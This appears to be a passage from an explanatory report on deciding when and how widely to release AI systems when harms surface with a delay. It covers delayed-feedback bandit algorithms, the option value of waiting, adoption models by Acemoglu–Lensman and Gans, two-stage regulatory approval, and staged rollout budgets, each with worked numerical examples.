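If harms take longer to surface for some options than for others, even the ranking of the options can be wrong. Suppose version A harms 3% of its users and version B harms 2%, but 30% of A's harms surface within the observation window, compared with 80% of B's. The observed rates are 0.9% and 1.6%, so the more harmful version looks safer.

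Manegueu and colleagues allow each option to have its own unknown lag, but they assume that the chance of a delay longer than m rounds is at most $m^{-\alpha}$ and that the learner knows α. The bound rules out harms that are never reported. Their algorithm, PatientBandits, is a form of UCB that widens the margin of uncertainty to allow for missing reports. When α is below one half, worst-case regret grows like $T^{1-\alpha}$. With α = 0.3 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 630, compared with 141 for two options without delay, ignoring constants.

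In one of their simulations, the better of two options was also the slower to report. PatientBandits identified it, but an earlier algorithm that assumed the same lag for both options did not, and that algorithm's regret rose in proportion to the number of rounds. Choosing a very small α guards against slow reports, but the researchers proved that any algorithm with the best possible guarantee for slow reports must have high regret on some problems where reports are fast.

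### When bad results take longest

The delay can also depend on how bad the result is. In clinical trials, for example, some side effects take longer than others to appear. Lancewicki and colleagues showed that the results received so far are then a biased sample, and that the bias can run in opposite directions for different options.

Suppose hospitals use each of two versions 100 times and report on every use. Version A injures ten patients and version B injures five. Harmless uses get an all-clear within a month. B's injuries are obvious at once, but A's take a year to discover. After six months, the developer has 90 good reports and no bad ones for A, and 95 good and five bad for B.

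The learner can account for missing results by calculating each version's injury rate twice, first assuming that every missing result is good and then that every missing result is bad. A's injury rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and B's is 5%. Since B's rate falls within A's range, the learner should not yet reject either version.

Narrowing these ranges takes time. When delay is unrelated to the result, the method of Lancewicki and colleagues needs to wait for only about half the reports. When the two are related, their bound depends on how long it takes for all but a fraction Δ/4 of the reports to arrive, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other. If Δ is 0.1, that means 97.5% of reports. If delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of six months, half the reports arrive within about four months, but 97.5% take about 22 months.

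Shared features make the problem harder. For linear bandits with n features and delays that depend on the loss, Schlisselberg and colleagues (2026) proved that the delay penalty is about √n times the mean delay of the slowest option, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the penalty with five features and a mean delay of 100 rounds is about 224, compared with 100 when delay is unrelated to loss.

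Their algorithm fixes the list of trials it will learn from before any results arrive, so that quick results cannot take the place of slow ones. It then waits until all but a fraction ε/√n of each option's results have arrived, where n is the number of features and ε is the error it will tolerate. For five features and an error of 0.1, this means waiting for 95.5% of them. It fills in each option's missing results twice, once to make the option look as good as possible and once to make it look as bad as possible. It drops an option only if its best case is clearly worse than another option's worst case.

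The researchers also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can avoid the factor √n in general. However, their proof uses a problem that needs more than 300 features and about 400 options when the mean delay is 100 rounds. A developer with four options can avoid the factor by ignoring the shared features and treating the options as unrelated.

### When silence is a bad sign

When a computer sends a packet of data across a network, the delay itself is the loss, so a longer wait for a reply means a worse route. In *Delay as Payoff in MAB*, Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study bandits of this kind, in which the delay is D times the loss and D is the longest possible delay. If D is 100 and no result has arrived after 40 rounds, the loss must be at least 0.4.

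Because of this, the delay penalty is about the mean delay of the best option, however slow the others are. If three options take 10, 50 and 100 rounds to report, the penalty is about 10. If long delays were good, as when a website wants visitors to stay, the penalty would be about 50, because neither of the two best options reports in the first 50 rounds and the learner can't tell them apart until then.

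This advantage disappears when options share features. The 2026 paper by Schlisselberg and colleagues proves that the penalty can then be of order D even if the best option reports immediately. The learner may have to try slow options to learn about others, so it can no longer identify a bad option by its many missing reports.

In AI deployment, too, some of the worst harms are the slowest to appear. A garbled word in a doctor's note is noticed within a day, whereas a shortage of people who can review code takes years to develop. But the network model is a poor fit for AI because a harmless decision in that model produces immediate feedback. A harmless AI release normally produces no report of harm, so a long silence is consistent with both the best outcome and the worst.

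Suppose a release has a 15% chance of causing a mild harm, with a loss of 1 and an average delay of three months before it surfaces, and a 5% chance of causing a severe harm, with a loss of 20 and an average delay of 24 months. After a year of silence, the probability of harm has fallen from 20% to 4%, but the expected loss has fallen only from 1.15 to 0.73. Most mild harms would have surfaced by then, so severe harm accounts for more than nine tenths of the remaining probability. A developer who looks only at the probability of harm will therefore be too reassured.

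A developer can make silence more informative by asking for reports of good outcomes too. If every hospital has to report after a review even when it found no injuries, a late report is a reason to investigate.

### Reports without a version number

So far, the learner has always known which decision each report concerns. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that receives only the sum of the payoffs arriving in each round, with no record of which decisions produced them.

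The algorithm uses each option in long, unbroken runs. Payoffs from earlier options arrive during a run, and some of the run's own payoffs arrive after it ends. On average, this changes the run's total by no more than the mean delay. In a run of 1,000 rounds with a mean delay of 100, this shifts the estimated payoff per round by at most 0.1 on average. After each phase, the algorithm drops the options that are clearly worse. It then uses one of the remaining options for a while and discards the payoffs that arrive, so that late payoffs from one phase don't contaminate the next.

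If the learner knows the mean delay E[τ] and a suitable upper limit on delays, regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{KT\log K}+K\,E[\tau].$$

For two options, 10,000 rounds and a mean delay of 100, this bound is about 341 without constants and logarithms, provided no payoff takes more than about 159 rounds to arrive. The earlier bound of Joulani and colleagues for labeled reports is of the same order. If the learner knows only the mean delay, the second term is multiplied by log T, which is about 9 here.

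*Adaptive Algorithms for Multi-armed Bandit with Composite and Anonymous Feedback* (2020) presents algorithms that don't need to know the delay. But according to *Stochastic Submodular Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Bandit Feedback* (2023), all such methods have to repeat each action many times. This is unnecessary when reports are labeled. In the adversarial setting, *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback* (2022) gives regret of about √(DKT), which is 1,414 for the same two options and a delay of 100. This figure assumes that outcomes do not react to the learner's earlier choices.

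Suppose a developer replaces its model every two months, use is steady, and reporting lags are exponentially distributed with a mean of six months. Only about 15% of the reports that arrive while a version is in use will concern that version. A new version that did twice as much harm as its predecessors would therefore raise the number of reports during those two months by only 15%, which the developer could easily mistake for noise. If the developer replaced its model once a year instead, 57% of the reports would concern the version in use.

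Several versions are often in use at the same time, because some customers upgrade later than others. The method of Pike-Burke and colleagues doesn't apply then, since it assumes that the learner uses one option at a time. Storing the version number with every output is much easier, and lets whoever investigates an injury tell which model was involved. Version numbers don't help with a harm such as the loss of skilled reviewers, which no single output causes.

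### Blaming the wrong release

When reports don't identify the release that caused an injury, a developer may assign them to releases by guessing the lag. Suppose full release causes ten injuries a month, limited release causes two, and reports take a month to arrive. The developer switches between the two policies each month and believes that reports are immediate. It receives ten reports in each month of limited release, all about the previous month's full release, and two in each month of full release, so it concludes that full release is safer.

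If the developer then stays with full release, it receives ten reports every month and discovers its mistake. But if it switches back to limited release, it again receives ten reports in the first month.

Li and Pei analyse this problem in general. In each period, a decision-maker takes an action and sees an outcome that depends on its action k* periods earlier. It believes the outcome depends on its action k′ periods earlier. It has several hypotheses about how actions affect outcomes, including the true one, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Every action produces outcomes that help tell the hypotheses apart.

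A decision-maker with a correct belief about the lag almost surely ends up taking the best action for good. If its belief is wrong, it still cannot settle on an inferior action, because when it takes the same action every time, it doesn't matter which period it credits for the outcome, and it learns the truth. But it may never settle on any action. Li and Pei proved that, for some problems and prior beliefs, the long-run share of periods in which it takes the best action can be arbitrarily close to zero.

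One of their examples has two actions and two false hypotheses, each of which recommends a different action. The results of either action favour the hypothesis that recommends the other action, so the decision-maker keeps switching. After each switch, it attributes the old action's outcome to the new action. That outcome would be very unlikely for the new action under the true hypothesis, so the true hypothesis loses credibility. If we set the smallest probabilities in the example to 1%, the decision-maker typically switches every three periods. Each cycle of two switches makes the true hypothesis about 100 times less likely relative to either false one, and the four periods without a switch are too few to make up for this.

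The theorem shows that such cycles are possible, not that they are common. In the example, the decision-maker must also initially think the true hypothesis is improbable. Uncertainty about the lag does not remove the problem if the true lag is not among the values the decision-maker considers. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping each policy in place for much longer than any plausible lag before judging it.

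Somebody who knows the true lag can also exploit those who don't. In Li and Pei's model, a policymaker wants a reform, and the public can veto it but wrongly expects its effects to be immediate. If the reform is bad for the public, each period in which it continues gives the public evidence against it, but each switch into or out of it misleads the public in its favour. In their two-outcome example, with a lag of one period, these effects cancel out if the policymaker runs the reform for three periods and pauses it for one. Once the public favours the reform, the policymaker can therefore keep it in place almost three quarters of the time. Similarly, a developer who knows that harms surface late could alternate releases with pauses, and a regulator who expects harms at once would blame the pauses for harms that the releases caused.

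## Whether to release now or wait for more information

After a release, a lack of reported harms is weak evidence of safety until most harms would have had time to appear. A developer that wants better evidence before it exposes people to a system can postpone the release. How much waiting helps depends on what the developer would learn in the meantime and whether it could withdraw the system later.

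### What it is worth to keep the choice open

Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of b = 1 in each period it is used. With probability μ = 0.3 it also does damage of h = 3 per period, which makes its payoff −2. There are two periods, and a payoff in the second counts δ = 0.9 times as much as one in the first. The system's expected payoff is 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 per period, so a developer that releases it in both periods and learns nothing can expect a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

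Now suppose that tests during the first period will show for certain whether the system is harmful. A developer that waits for them releases the system only if it is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63. Waiting without the tests would be worth only 0.09. The difference of 0.54 is the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before deciding. It equals 0.9 × 0.3 × 2, because the tests let the developer avoid a loss of 2 that would occur with probability 0.3, one period from now.

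Whether the developer should wait for this information depends on whether it can withdraw the system after release. If it can, releasing now yields 0.1 in the first period and the same 0.63 in the second as waiting would, so waiting only forgoes 0.1. If the release is permanent, releasing now is worth 0.19 and waiting is worth 0.63. A developer that made a permanent release because the average payoff is positive would therefore be 0.44 worse off than if it had waited.

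Economists call this advantage of waiting an *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, using the example of developing a natural area that could never be restored. They showed that even a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk should require expected benefits to exceed expected costs by some margin, because development removes the chance to use later information. Claude Henry showed in the same year that people who replace uncertain payoffs with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied the idea to firms, which give up an option whenever they make an investment they can't undo. In practice, as Tewari summarises it, a firm should generally want more than a positive expected return before it commits.

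The tests in the example produce their results without a release. If only use would reveal the harm, waiting would be worth 0.09.

| How the developer learns | Can it withdraw? | Release to everyone now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting | Yes | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| By waiting | No | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| By doing | Yes | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| By doing | No | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree about which half of this table applies.

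### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about harms as time passes, however little it uses the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology has probability μ of turning out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance λ of arriving each year. A sector using the new technology when the disaster arrives has probability η of being unable to switch back.

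Let Q_O and Q_N be the output a sector gets from the old and the new technology, which grow at rates g_O and g_N, and let ρ be the discount rate. Damage in sector i is h_i times Q_N. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, sector i should adopt it once

$$Q_N-Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(h_i-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the extra output from adopting today. On the right, μλη is the chance per year of a disaster that the sector can't escape. The bracket is what the sector would then lose permanently, which is the old technology's output plus the new technology's damage in excess of its own output. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and Q_N rises relative to the old technology's level, so more sectors meet the condition.

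Their numerical example starts with a 20% probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser misuses. A disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and the two technologies start out equally good. As long as no disaster occurs, the formula gives these shares of sectors that should have adopted:

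| Year | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

At the slower rate of improvement, no sector should adopt for about 18 years. Most then adopt within a decade or two, once the probability of disaster has dropped to a few per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman call this path convex, meaning that adoption accelerates. Such a path is typical of their model, but when sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology and not in how much damage it does, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

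Surprisingly, the table shows that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades. Damage is proportional to the technology's capability, so faster improvement would mean more damage after a disaster. Faster improvement also makes delay matter less. When output grows at 3.8% and the discount rate is 4%, output in the distant future counts almost as much as output today, so losing a few years matters far less than a permanent disaster.

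Both reasons depend on assumptions that a critic could reject. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage in each sector fixed as the technology improves. Under this assumption, faster improvement speeds up optimal adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. They think it more natural for AI's damage to grow in proportion to its capability. This seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation but less so for, for example, a biased hiring tool, which need not do more damage as it becomes more capable. The 3.8% growth rate is also very close to 4%, where the model breaks down because the technology's value without a disaster would be infinite. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the parameters are very uncertain. The case for a gradual start is more robust than the estimate of 40 or 60 years.

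Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. In another of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm in a sector with damage of 4 accounts for only 2, while a firm in a sector with damage of 1 accounts for all of it. At the slower growth rate, every sector then adopts within about 30 years instead of 43. A uniform tax on use delays adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. For instance, if AI-generated disinformation is profitable for social media platforms, they may be among the earliest adopters despite the harm to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring adoption in the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until the technology has proved relatively safe elsewhere.

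The model's conclusion depends mostly on its assumption about learning. A disaster arrives on the same date whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so a society that has adopted nothing learns of the danger just as early and suffers no damage. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post about an earlier version of their paper, replied that early adoption may help people learn, especially if it is selective. The published paper accepts that this might justify experiments in a few sectors and leaves the question to future work.

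### Learning by doing

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) addresses that question and finds that learning by doing usually favours faster adoption. His model has two periods, as in the opening example. A planner chooses a share x of full adoption in the first period. If the system is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x, which rises from zero with no release to one with full release. If no harm comes to light, the planner lowers its estimate of the probability of harm and decides again.

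When the planner can reverse adoption, it should release the system either to everyone or to nobody. Full release brings b − μh in the first period. In the second, it brings b if the system is harmless, and nothing if it is harmful, because the planner withdraws it. Full release is therefore worthwhile if

$$b-\mu h+\delta(1-\mu)b>0,\quad\text{or}\quad \mu<\frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{h+\delta b}.$$

With b = 1, h = 3 and δ = 0.9, the cut-off is 0.49. (Gans (2024), a draft of the paper, has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the cut-off to 0.90, but the payoff formula in the same draft gives 0.49.) Without learning, the planner should release the system only if μ is below b/h = 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.49, the planner expects a loss in the first period but releases the system anyway to learn from the result.

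In this range, the two assumptions about learning lead to opposite decisions on a reversible release. At μ = 0.4, full release is worth −0.2 + 0.54 = 0.34. If people can learn only by doing, the alternative is worth nothing, so the planner should release. If tests would give the same answer without a release, waiting is worth 0.54, so the planner should wait.

When adoption is irreversible, a warning comes too late for those who have already adopted and helps only the remaining 1 − x. The planner's expected payoff is

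$$(x+\delta)(b-\mu h)+\delta\mu(h-b)\,x(1-x),$$

provided it would go on to full adoption if it saw no harm. The product x(1 − x) is the chance that use reveals the harm, multiplied by the share of adoption that the planner can still prevent. It is largest at one half. A positive average payoff pushes the best choice above one half and a negative one pushes it below:

$$x^*=\frac12+\frac{b-\mu h}{2\delta\mu(h-b)}.$$

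At μ = 0.3, this gives 0.5 + 0.1/1.08, or about 59%. Releasing to 59% is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full release and 0.09 for waiting.

For these values of b, h and δ, full release is best when μ is below 0.21. Above that, the best share falls gradually, to 50% at μ = 0.33 and 41% at about μ = 0.375, where it drops to zero. A planner with μ between 0.33 and 0.375 would reject the system if it could learn nothing, but to learn, it should permanently release the system to nearly half of all users. A planner with μ = 0.25 would release to everyone if it could learn nothing, but should now withhold the system from some users. Gans sums this up by saying that learning by doing makes an optimist more cautious and a pessimist bolder when adoption is irreversible.

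He calls the alternative "lab learning". If adoption is permanent and μ = 0.3, waiting for laboratory tests is better than releasing at once as long as the tests detect a harmful system more than about 19% of the time.

The 59% figure depends on the chance of finding harm being proportional to the share of users. If the chance instead rose with the square root of the share, a release to a quarter of users would have a 50% chance of revealing the harm, and the best share would be 41%. If a release to 10% of users always revealed it, the best share would be 10%, and the expected payoff would more than double, to 0.59. In a column on his research, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and reforms that make AI adoption easier to reverse.

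Limiting the harm a system can do also lowers the value of learning about that harm. If better safeguards cut h from 3 to 2, the system's average payoff at μ = 0.3 rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per period, and the value of information falls from 0.54 to 0.27. Gans therefore treats limiting harm and releasing faster to learn as substitutes.

### When the lesson arrives late

In Gans's model, any sign of harm from the first period arrives before the next decision. One can extend the reversible case to a longer lag and an unlimited number of periods. Suppose that full release is certain to reveal any harm after D periods, and that the developer then withdraws the system completely. A harmless system brings b in every period, while a harmful one brings b − h for D periods and nothing afterwards. Releasing is then better than never releasing if

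$$\mu<\frac{b}{(1-\delta^{D})\,h+\delta^{D}\,b}.$$

With b = 1, h = 3 and δ = 0.9, the highest acceptable probability of harm is:

| Lag in periods | Highest acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.41 |
| 24 | 0.35 |
| No learning | 0.33 |

The threshold for a lag of one period is much higher than Gans's 0.49 because a harmless system now brings benefits forever instead of for just one more period. One period of harm is small compared with such a long run of benefits. As the lag grows, the developer does harm for longer before it learns anything, and the benefits of learning come later, so the threshold falls towards b/h, its value if the developer never learned anything.

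The discount factor can also stand for the chance that a model is still in use one period later. With a factor of 0.9, a model lasts ten periods on average, and δ^D is the chance that it is still in use when the evidence arrives. For a model with an average life of C periods, this chance is roughly $e^{-D/C}$, as in the earlier discussion of irregular release dates. The threshold is 0.84 at a lag ratio (D/C) of 0.1, 0.44 at a ratio of 1, and 0.34 at a ratio of 3, which corresponds to releases every two months and a six-month lag. At a ratio of 3, a developer can hardly justify releasing a model in order to learn about that model, though the developer might still learn something useful about the next one.

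The formula assumes that harm always comes to light and that withdrawal always works. If either fails 30% of the time, the threshold for a lag of four periods falls from 0.59 to 0.48.

The model also assumes that the developer would learn nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that laboratory tests would eventually reveal the harm. If the tests take no longer than detection in use, the threshold is 0.33 whatever the detection lag, because a developer that waits learns at least as soon as one that releases. With a lag of four periods and tests that take eight, the threshold is 0.45. The choice between releasing and waiting therefore depends on which would uncover the harm sooner and by how much, so showing that use would uncover it is not enough to justify a release.

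### Testing on a limited group

A small release allows learning by doing without exposing everyone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* how a regulator could get developers to do this when the two disagree about the risk. In their model, a developer can sell an algorithm to everyone at once or to a limited number of users. A test with more users is more likely to produce information, but with diminishing returns. The results are public, and in the second period the developer either releases the algorithm widely or withdraws it. Developers are more optimistic than society and bear only a small part of the harm to others.

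Suppose the chance of getting an answer equals the square root of the share of people in the test. Let c be the expected loss if everyone used the algorithm during the test period, and g the expected later gain from having an answer. The best share to test is (g/(2c))². If the regulator thinks g is 0.6 times c, it wants a test on 9% of people. A developer that thinks g is 1.2 times c, because it expects less harm and ignores most of the harm it does expect, wants to test on 36%.

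The textbook remedy is a tax equal to the harm done to others. If developers pay it after the harm occurs, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and still releases too much. A tax paid in advance on expected harm could work, but it would have to correct for each developer's beliefs by charging optimists more. Developers would then pretend to be pessimists. A single tax rate would at best get the average test size right, with some developers testing on too many people and others on too few.

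Guerreiro and colleagues propose two-stage approval instead. If the regulator considers the risk low, it allows immediate release. Otherwise it requires a test first and limits it to the share of people it thinks best, which is 9% in the example. Every developer in the model wants to test on at least that many people, so they all choose exactly 9%, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. After the test, the regulator uses the results and its own judgement of the risk to approve a wide release or order a withdrawal. The scheme also works when a developer can't pay for all the damage it might do, which makes a tax on actual harm much less effective.

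The regulator still needs to estimate the benefits, the risk, and how informative a test of a given size would be. The model also measures success by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that misjudges the risk will enforce a limit based on that mistake. A developer more pessimistic than the regulator would choose a smaller test than the limit allows, and the limit cannot make it run a larger one.

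Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a recent example of such a test. They also point to the testing of self-driving vehicles and to financial regulation, where more than 50 authorities now let firms try out products on a limited number of customers under supervision.

All this depends on harm appearing before the test ends. In the model, the harm per user during the test equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero. A test may therefore make an algorithm look safer or more dangerous than it is, but is not biased towards either. Slow harms break this assumption, because a short test will nearly always make them look smaller than they are.

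Suppose an algorithm has a 20% chance of being harmful, and the time the harm takes to surface is exponentially distributed with a mean of two years. If a three-month test finds nothing, the probability of harm falls only to 18%. If the harm would be ten times the benefit, a wide release is worthwhile only when that probability is below 10%. Reaching that threshold would take about 20 months of testing without a report of harm, by which time the developer may have replaced the model several times. A regulator that treated the three-month test as a pass would approve a release with a negative expected value. Testing on more people would help only if a larger group revealed the harm sooner, which it would not if the harm takes two years to develop in anyone.

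The value of a test release also depends on whether it can be withdrawn. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that testing gains nothing when release is irreversible, so the regulator approves algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected social costs and bans the rest. But an irreversible test can still be useful if the test group is small. In Gans's model, a permanent release to some users still protects the others, because the planner can stop before they adopt.

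Tewari reaches a similar recommendation, "pilot early, commit late", but for a firm that wants to use AI rather than a regulator worried about harm. Full deployment earns money at once, but the installed system captures only part of later progress in AI. A pilot earns nothing at first but teaches the firm how to use AI well, and it beats waiting whenever this skill is worth more than the pilot costs. In one of the paper's illustrations, AI becomes 80% better on average by the next period. If an early system captures a fifth of that improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. If it captures four fifths, deployment is the best choice, worth 0.358.

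Faster progress can therefore delay full deployment in this model too, but the reason is that today's system will become obsolete, not that tomorrow's could do more damage. A regulator can learn little about safety from the results, because a failed pilot in the model costs the firm a fixed sum and harms nobody else. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, presents the numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

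### Which harms can people learn about without a release?

Waiting provides new information only if someone produces it in the meantime. Economic Policy's summary of Gans's research makes the same point about calls for a pause on AI, since a pause in which nobody learns anything only postpones the decision. How much of this information a laboratory can produce depends on the kind of harm.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work when the process under study stays the same in real use, as it largely does for drugs, building materials and many other physical products. Among the risks of AI, dangerous technical capabilities probably fit this condition best. A developer can find out whether a model writes working attacks on software without giving the model to attackers. For these risks, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is more reasonable, and waiting for test results is quite valuable because nobody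 can undo an attack or recall a model whose weights have been published. Laboratory tests can't show how often criminals will use such a capability, but the developer may not need to know that to decide.

Tests before release find many ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong drug name in a doctor's note, and a limited release finds others that depend on how doctors speak and work. Such mistakes harm patients one at a time, so a trial in a few hospitals is a good guide to what would happen in hundreds. The system can usually be withdrawn, and reports of harm arrive within months. Two-stage approval suits these harms well, as long as the trial lasts longer than most reports take to arrive.

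Effects on jobs, schools and public debate fit Gans's assumption best, because they arise from the way many people adjust to a technology. In his example, generative AI in education may discourage students at first by making assessment harder, but later give them new, personal ways to learn. A laboratory study might detect the discouragement and miss the later benefit. A small trial can also miss effects, because universities and employers will not change what they expect of applicants if only one school allows AI, though they may if every school does.

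Acemoglu and Lensman use the same example to suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools once they are in general use, even if they turn out to harm learning. If both papers are right about education, the case for full release is much weaker there, because it depends on being able to reverse the decision. Gans's result for irreversible adoption then applies, and a planner who is neither very confident nor very worried should let some schools adopt the models and hold others back. The schools held back are useful only if they wait until the effects appear, which could take until a cohort of students reaches the job market.

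A decision-maker who waits can learn from others who deploy. A hospital that postpones a transcription tool for a year can read about injuries at hospitals that did not, and a small country can watch a large one. Each may be right to wait, but if they all do, there are no deployments to learn from. A regulator responsible for all the hospitals can't wait for others' results, so it has to decide which hospitals will go first.

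Waiting to release the coding assistant that displaces junior programmers produces little evidence about its effects, and using it produces evidence only after years, when it is too late to reverse those effects by withdrawing it. Thresholds that assume a release is reversible would therefore allow release too easily, even if they account for the delay in feedback. It would be safer for some firms to keep hiring and training juniors while others stop, which would provide a comparison and preserve a supply of people who can review code.

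## How fast to expand a release and when to withdraw it

After releasing a system to some people, a developer has to decide how quickly to add more users and what evidence should make it stop. The theorems on delayed feedback assume a fixed limit on the loss in any one round. If use is growing, that limit rises every month, so far more damage can occur in the last months of a feedback delay than in the first.

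Suppose use grows at a constant rate g and a harm comes to light D months after launch. Exposure up to that point, in user-months per initial user, is

$$\int_0^D e^{gt}\,dt=\frac{e^{gD}-1}{g}.$$

If use doubles every three months, g is about 0.23 a month. The table compares this with slower growth and no growth.

| Lag in months | Constant use | Use doubles every 12 months | Use doubles every 3 months |
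|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.2 | 13 |
| 12 | 12 | 17 | 65 |
| 24 | 24 | 52 | 1,100 |

If use is constant, a twelve-month feedback lag leads to four times as much exposure as a three-month lag. If use doubles every three months, it leads to fifteen times as much. With this growth, and if every user-month does the same harm, the loss grows exponentially with the lag until the product runs out of new users.

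How much growth adds to exposure during the lag depends on how many times use doubles in that period. Exposure is 44% higher than under constant use if use doubles once, and 5.4 times as high if it doubles four times. A developer who wants at most 20 user-months of exposure per initial user during a twelve-month lag must keep the doubling time at about nine months or longer.

Growth also leaves most outcomes unobserved at any given time. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) shows that in a clinical trial with a finite average delay, the share of patients still awaiting results shrinks to zero as the trial goes on. By contrast, when use of a product grows exponentially at rate $g$, the share of all use that took place within the last $D$ months approaches $1-e^{-gD}$. With a twelve-month lag and a doubling time of three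 months, that share is 94%, so the developer has results for only 6% of the product's use, however long it has been on sale.

More users also produce incidents sooner, but the reporting lag can cancel this advantage. Suppose a product starts with 100 users, and it takes 1,000 user-months to produce enough incidents to reveal a problem. That takes ten months if use stays constant and about five if it doubles every three months. But if the reports then take another twelve months to reach the developer, total exposure by then is 2,200 user-months with constant use and about 22,500 with growth.

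### Choosing the size of the next stage

Software companies often release updates in stages. Apple's App Store offers a fixed seven-day schedule, while Google Play lets developers vary the pace. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an algorithm that uses the results of earlier stages to set the size of the next one.

The developer first chooses a harm budget B, the largest total loss it will accept from the release, and a tolerance δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding that budget. At each stage, a random group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. The loss is the difference between how the first group fared and how the same people would have fared with the old version. Nobody can observe how they would have fared, so the algorithm estimates it from the users who kept the old version.

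The developer then divides the tolerance among the stages. Let $\Delta_t$ be the highest acceptable chance that stage t takes the total over budget, given that earlier stages did not. The overall chance stays below δ if

$$\prod_t (1-\Delta_t)\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

With ten stages and a tolerance of 5%, each stage can have a tolerance of about 0.51%.

The algorithm starts with a normal distribution for the average outcome of each version and updates it by Bayes' rule after every stage. It then forecasts the total loss if the next stage includes m users. Random variation among users adds variance to this forecast in proportion to m. Uncertainty about the new version's average outcome adds variance in proportion to m², because an error in that average affects every user. The algorithm picks the largest m that keeps the chance of exceeding the loss limit within $\Delta_t$, which only requires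 solving a quadratic equation, and adds nobody if no m qualifies. It never gives the new version to more than half the users, because an even split makes the comparison most informative.

Li and colleagues simulated ten stages of 500 users with a budget of 500, a variance of 10 between users, and a vague initial belief about both versions. With these settings and a 5% tolerance, the formula allows 13 users in the first stage. If the new version is better by 1 per user and the results match the true averages, the second stage rises to the maximum of 250 users.

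If the new version is worse by 1 per user, the first four stages have 13, 139, 139 and 35 users. After the second stage, the difference is 3.6 standard errors, enough to convince most statisticians that the new version is worse, but the algorithm still adds 139 users because they fit within the budget. By the end of the fourth stage, it has used 326 of the 500 in the budget. The budget limits the harm but doesn't determine when to withdraw the release, so a developer using the algorithm needs a separate rule for that.

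Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of several kinds of outcome, and the algorithm exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, within the 5% allowed. This held even when outcomes had only two possible values or included many extreme ones. The algorithm failed when the new version got worse at every stage, because it relied on earlier stages to assess each new one. In another simulation, the new version was harmful at first and improved later, as it might if the developer were repairing it. A small budget could then stop the release before it reached half the users, and reserving some of the budget for later stages helped it reach that point sooner.

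The researchers also applied the algorithm to a six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating individual users from group averages to protect privacy. LinkedIn's data scientists had set their schedule without an explicit budget. Their schedule roughly matched the algorithm's when the algorithm kept most of its budget for the last stages.

Rare disasters are much harder to budget for. Suppose the new version is as good as the old one except that one user in 10,000 suffers a loss of 10,000. The average loss is again 1 per user, but the first few stages will almost certainly show no difference. Under the same settings, the algorithm would expose about 2,200 users over ten stages. The chance that at least one of them suffers the loss is about 20%, and a single such loss is twenty times the budget.

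### Counting unknown results against the budget

Li and colleagues assume that the developer sees the outcomes of each stage before it chooses the size of the next. If outcomes arrive late, the developer has to count against the budget both the users it is about to add and the earlier users whose outcomes are still unknown.

Suppose results take four stages to arrive, and the developer adds 13 users in each of the first four stages because nothing bad has happened so far. It then has 52 users with unknown results. Under the initial belief, the chance that their combined loss exceeds 500 is 25%. To keep that chance at 0.51%, the developer can have only 13 users awaiting results at any time, or about three new users per stage. The first results free part of the budget and improve the forecast, so the next stages can be larger.

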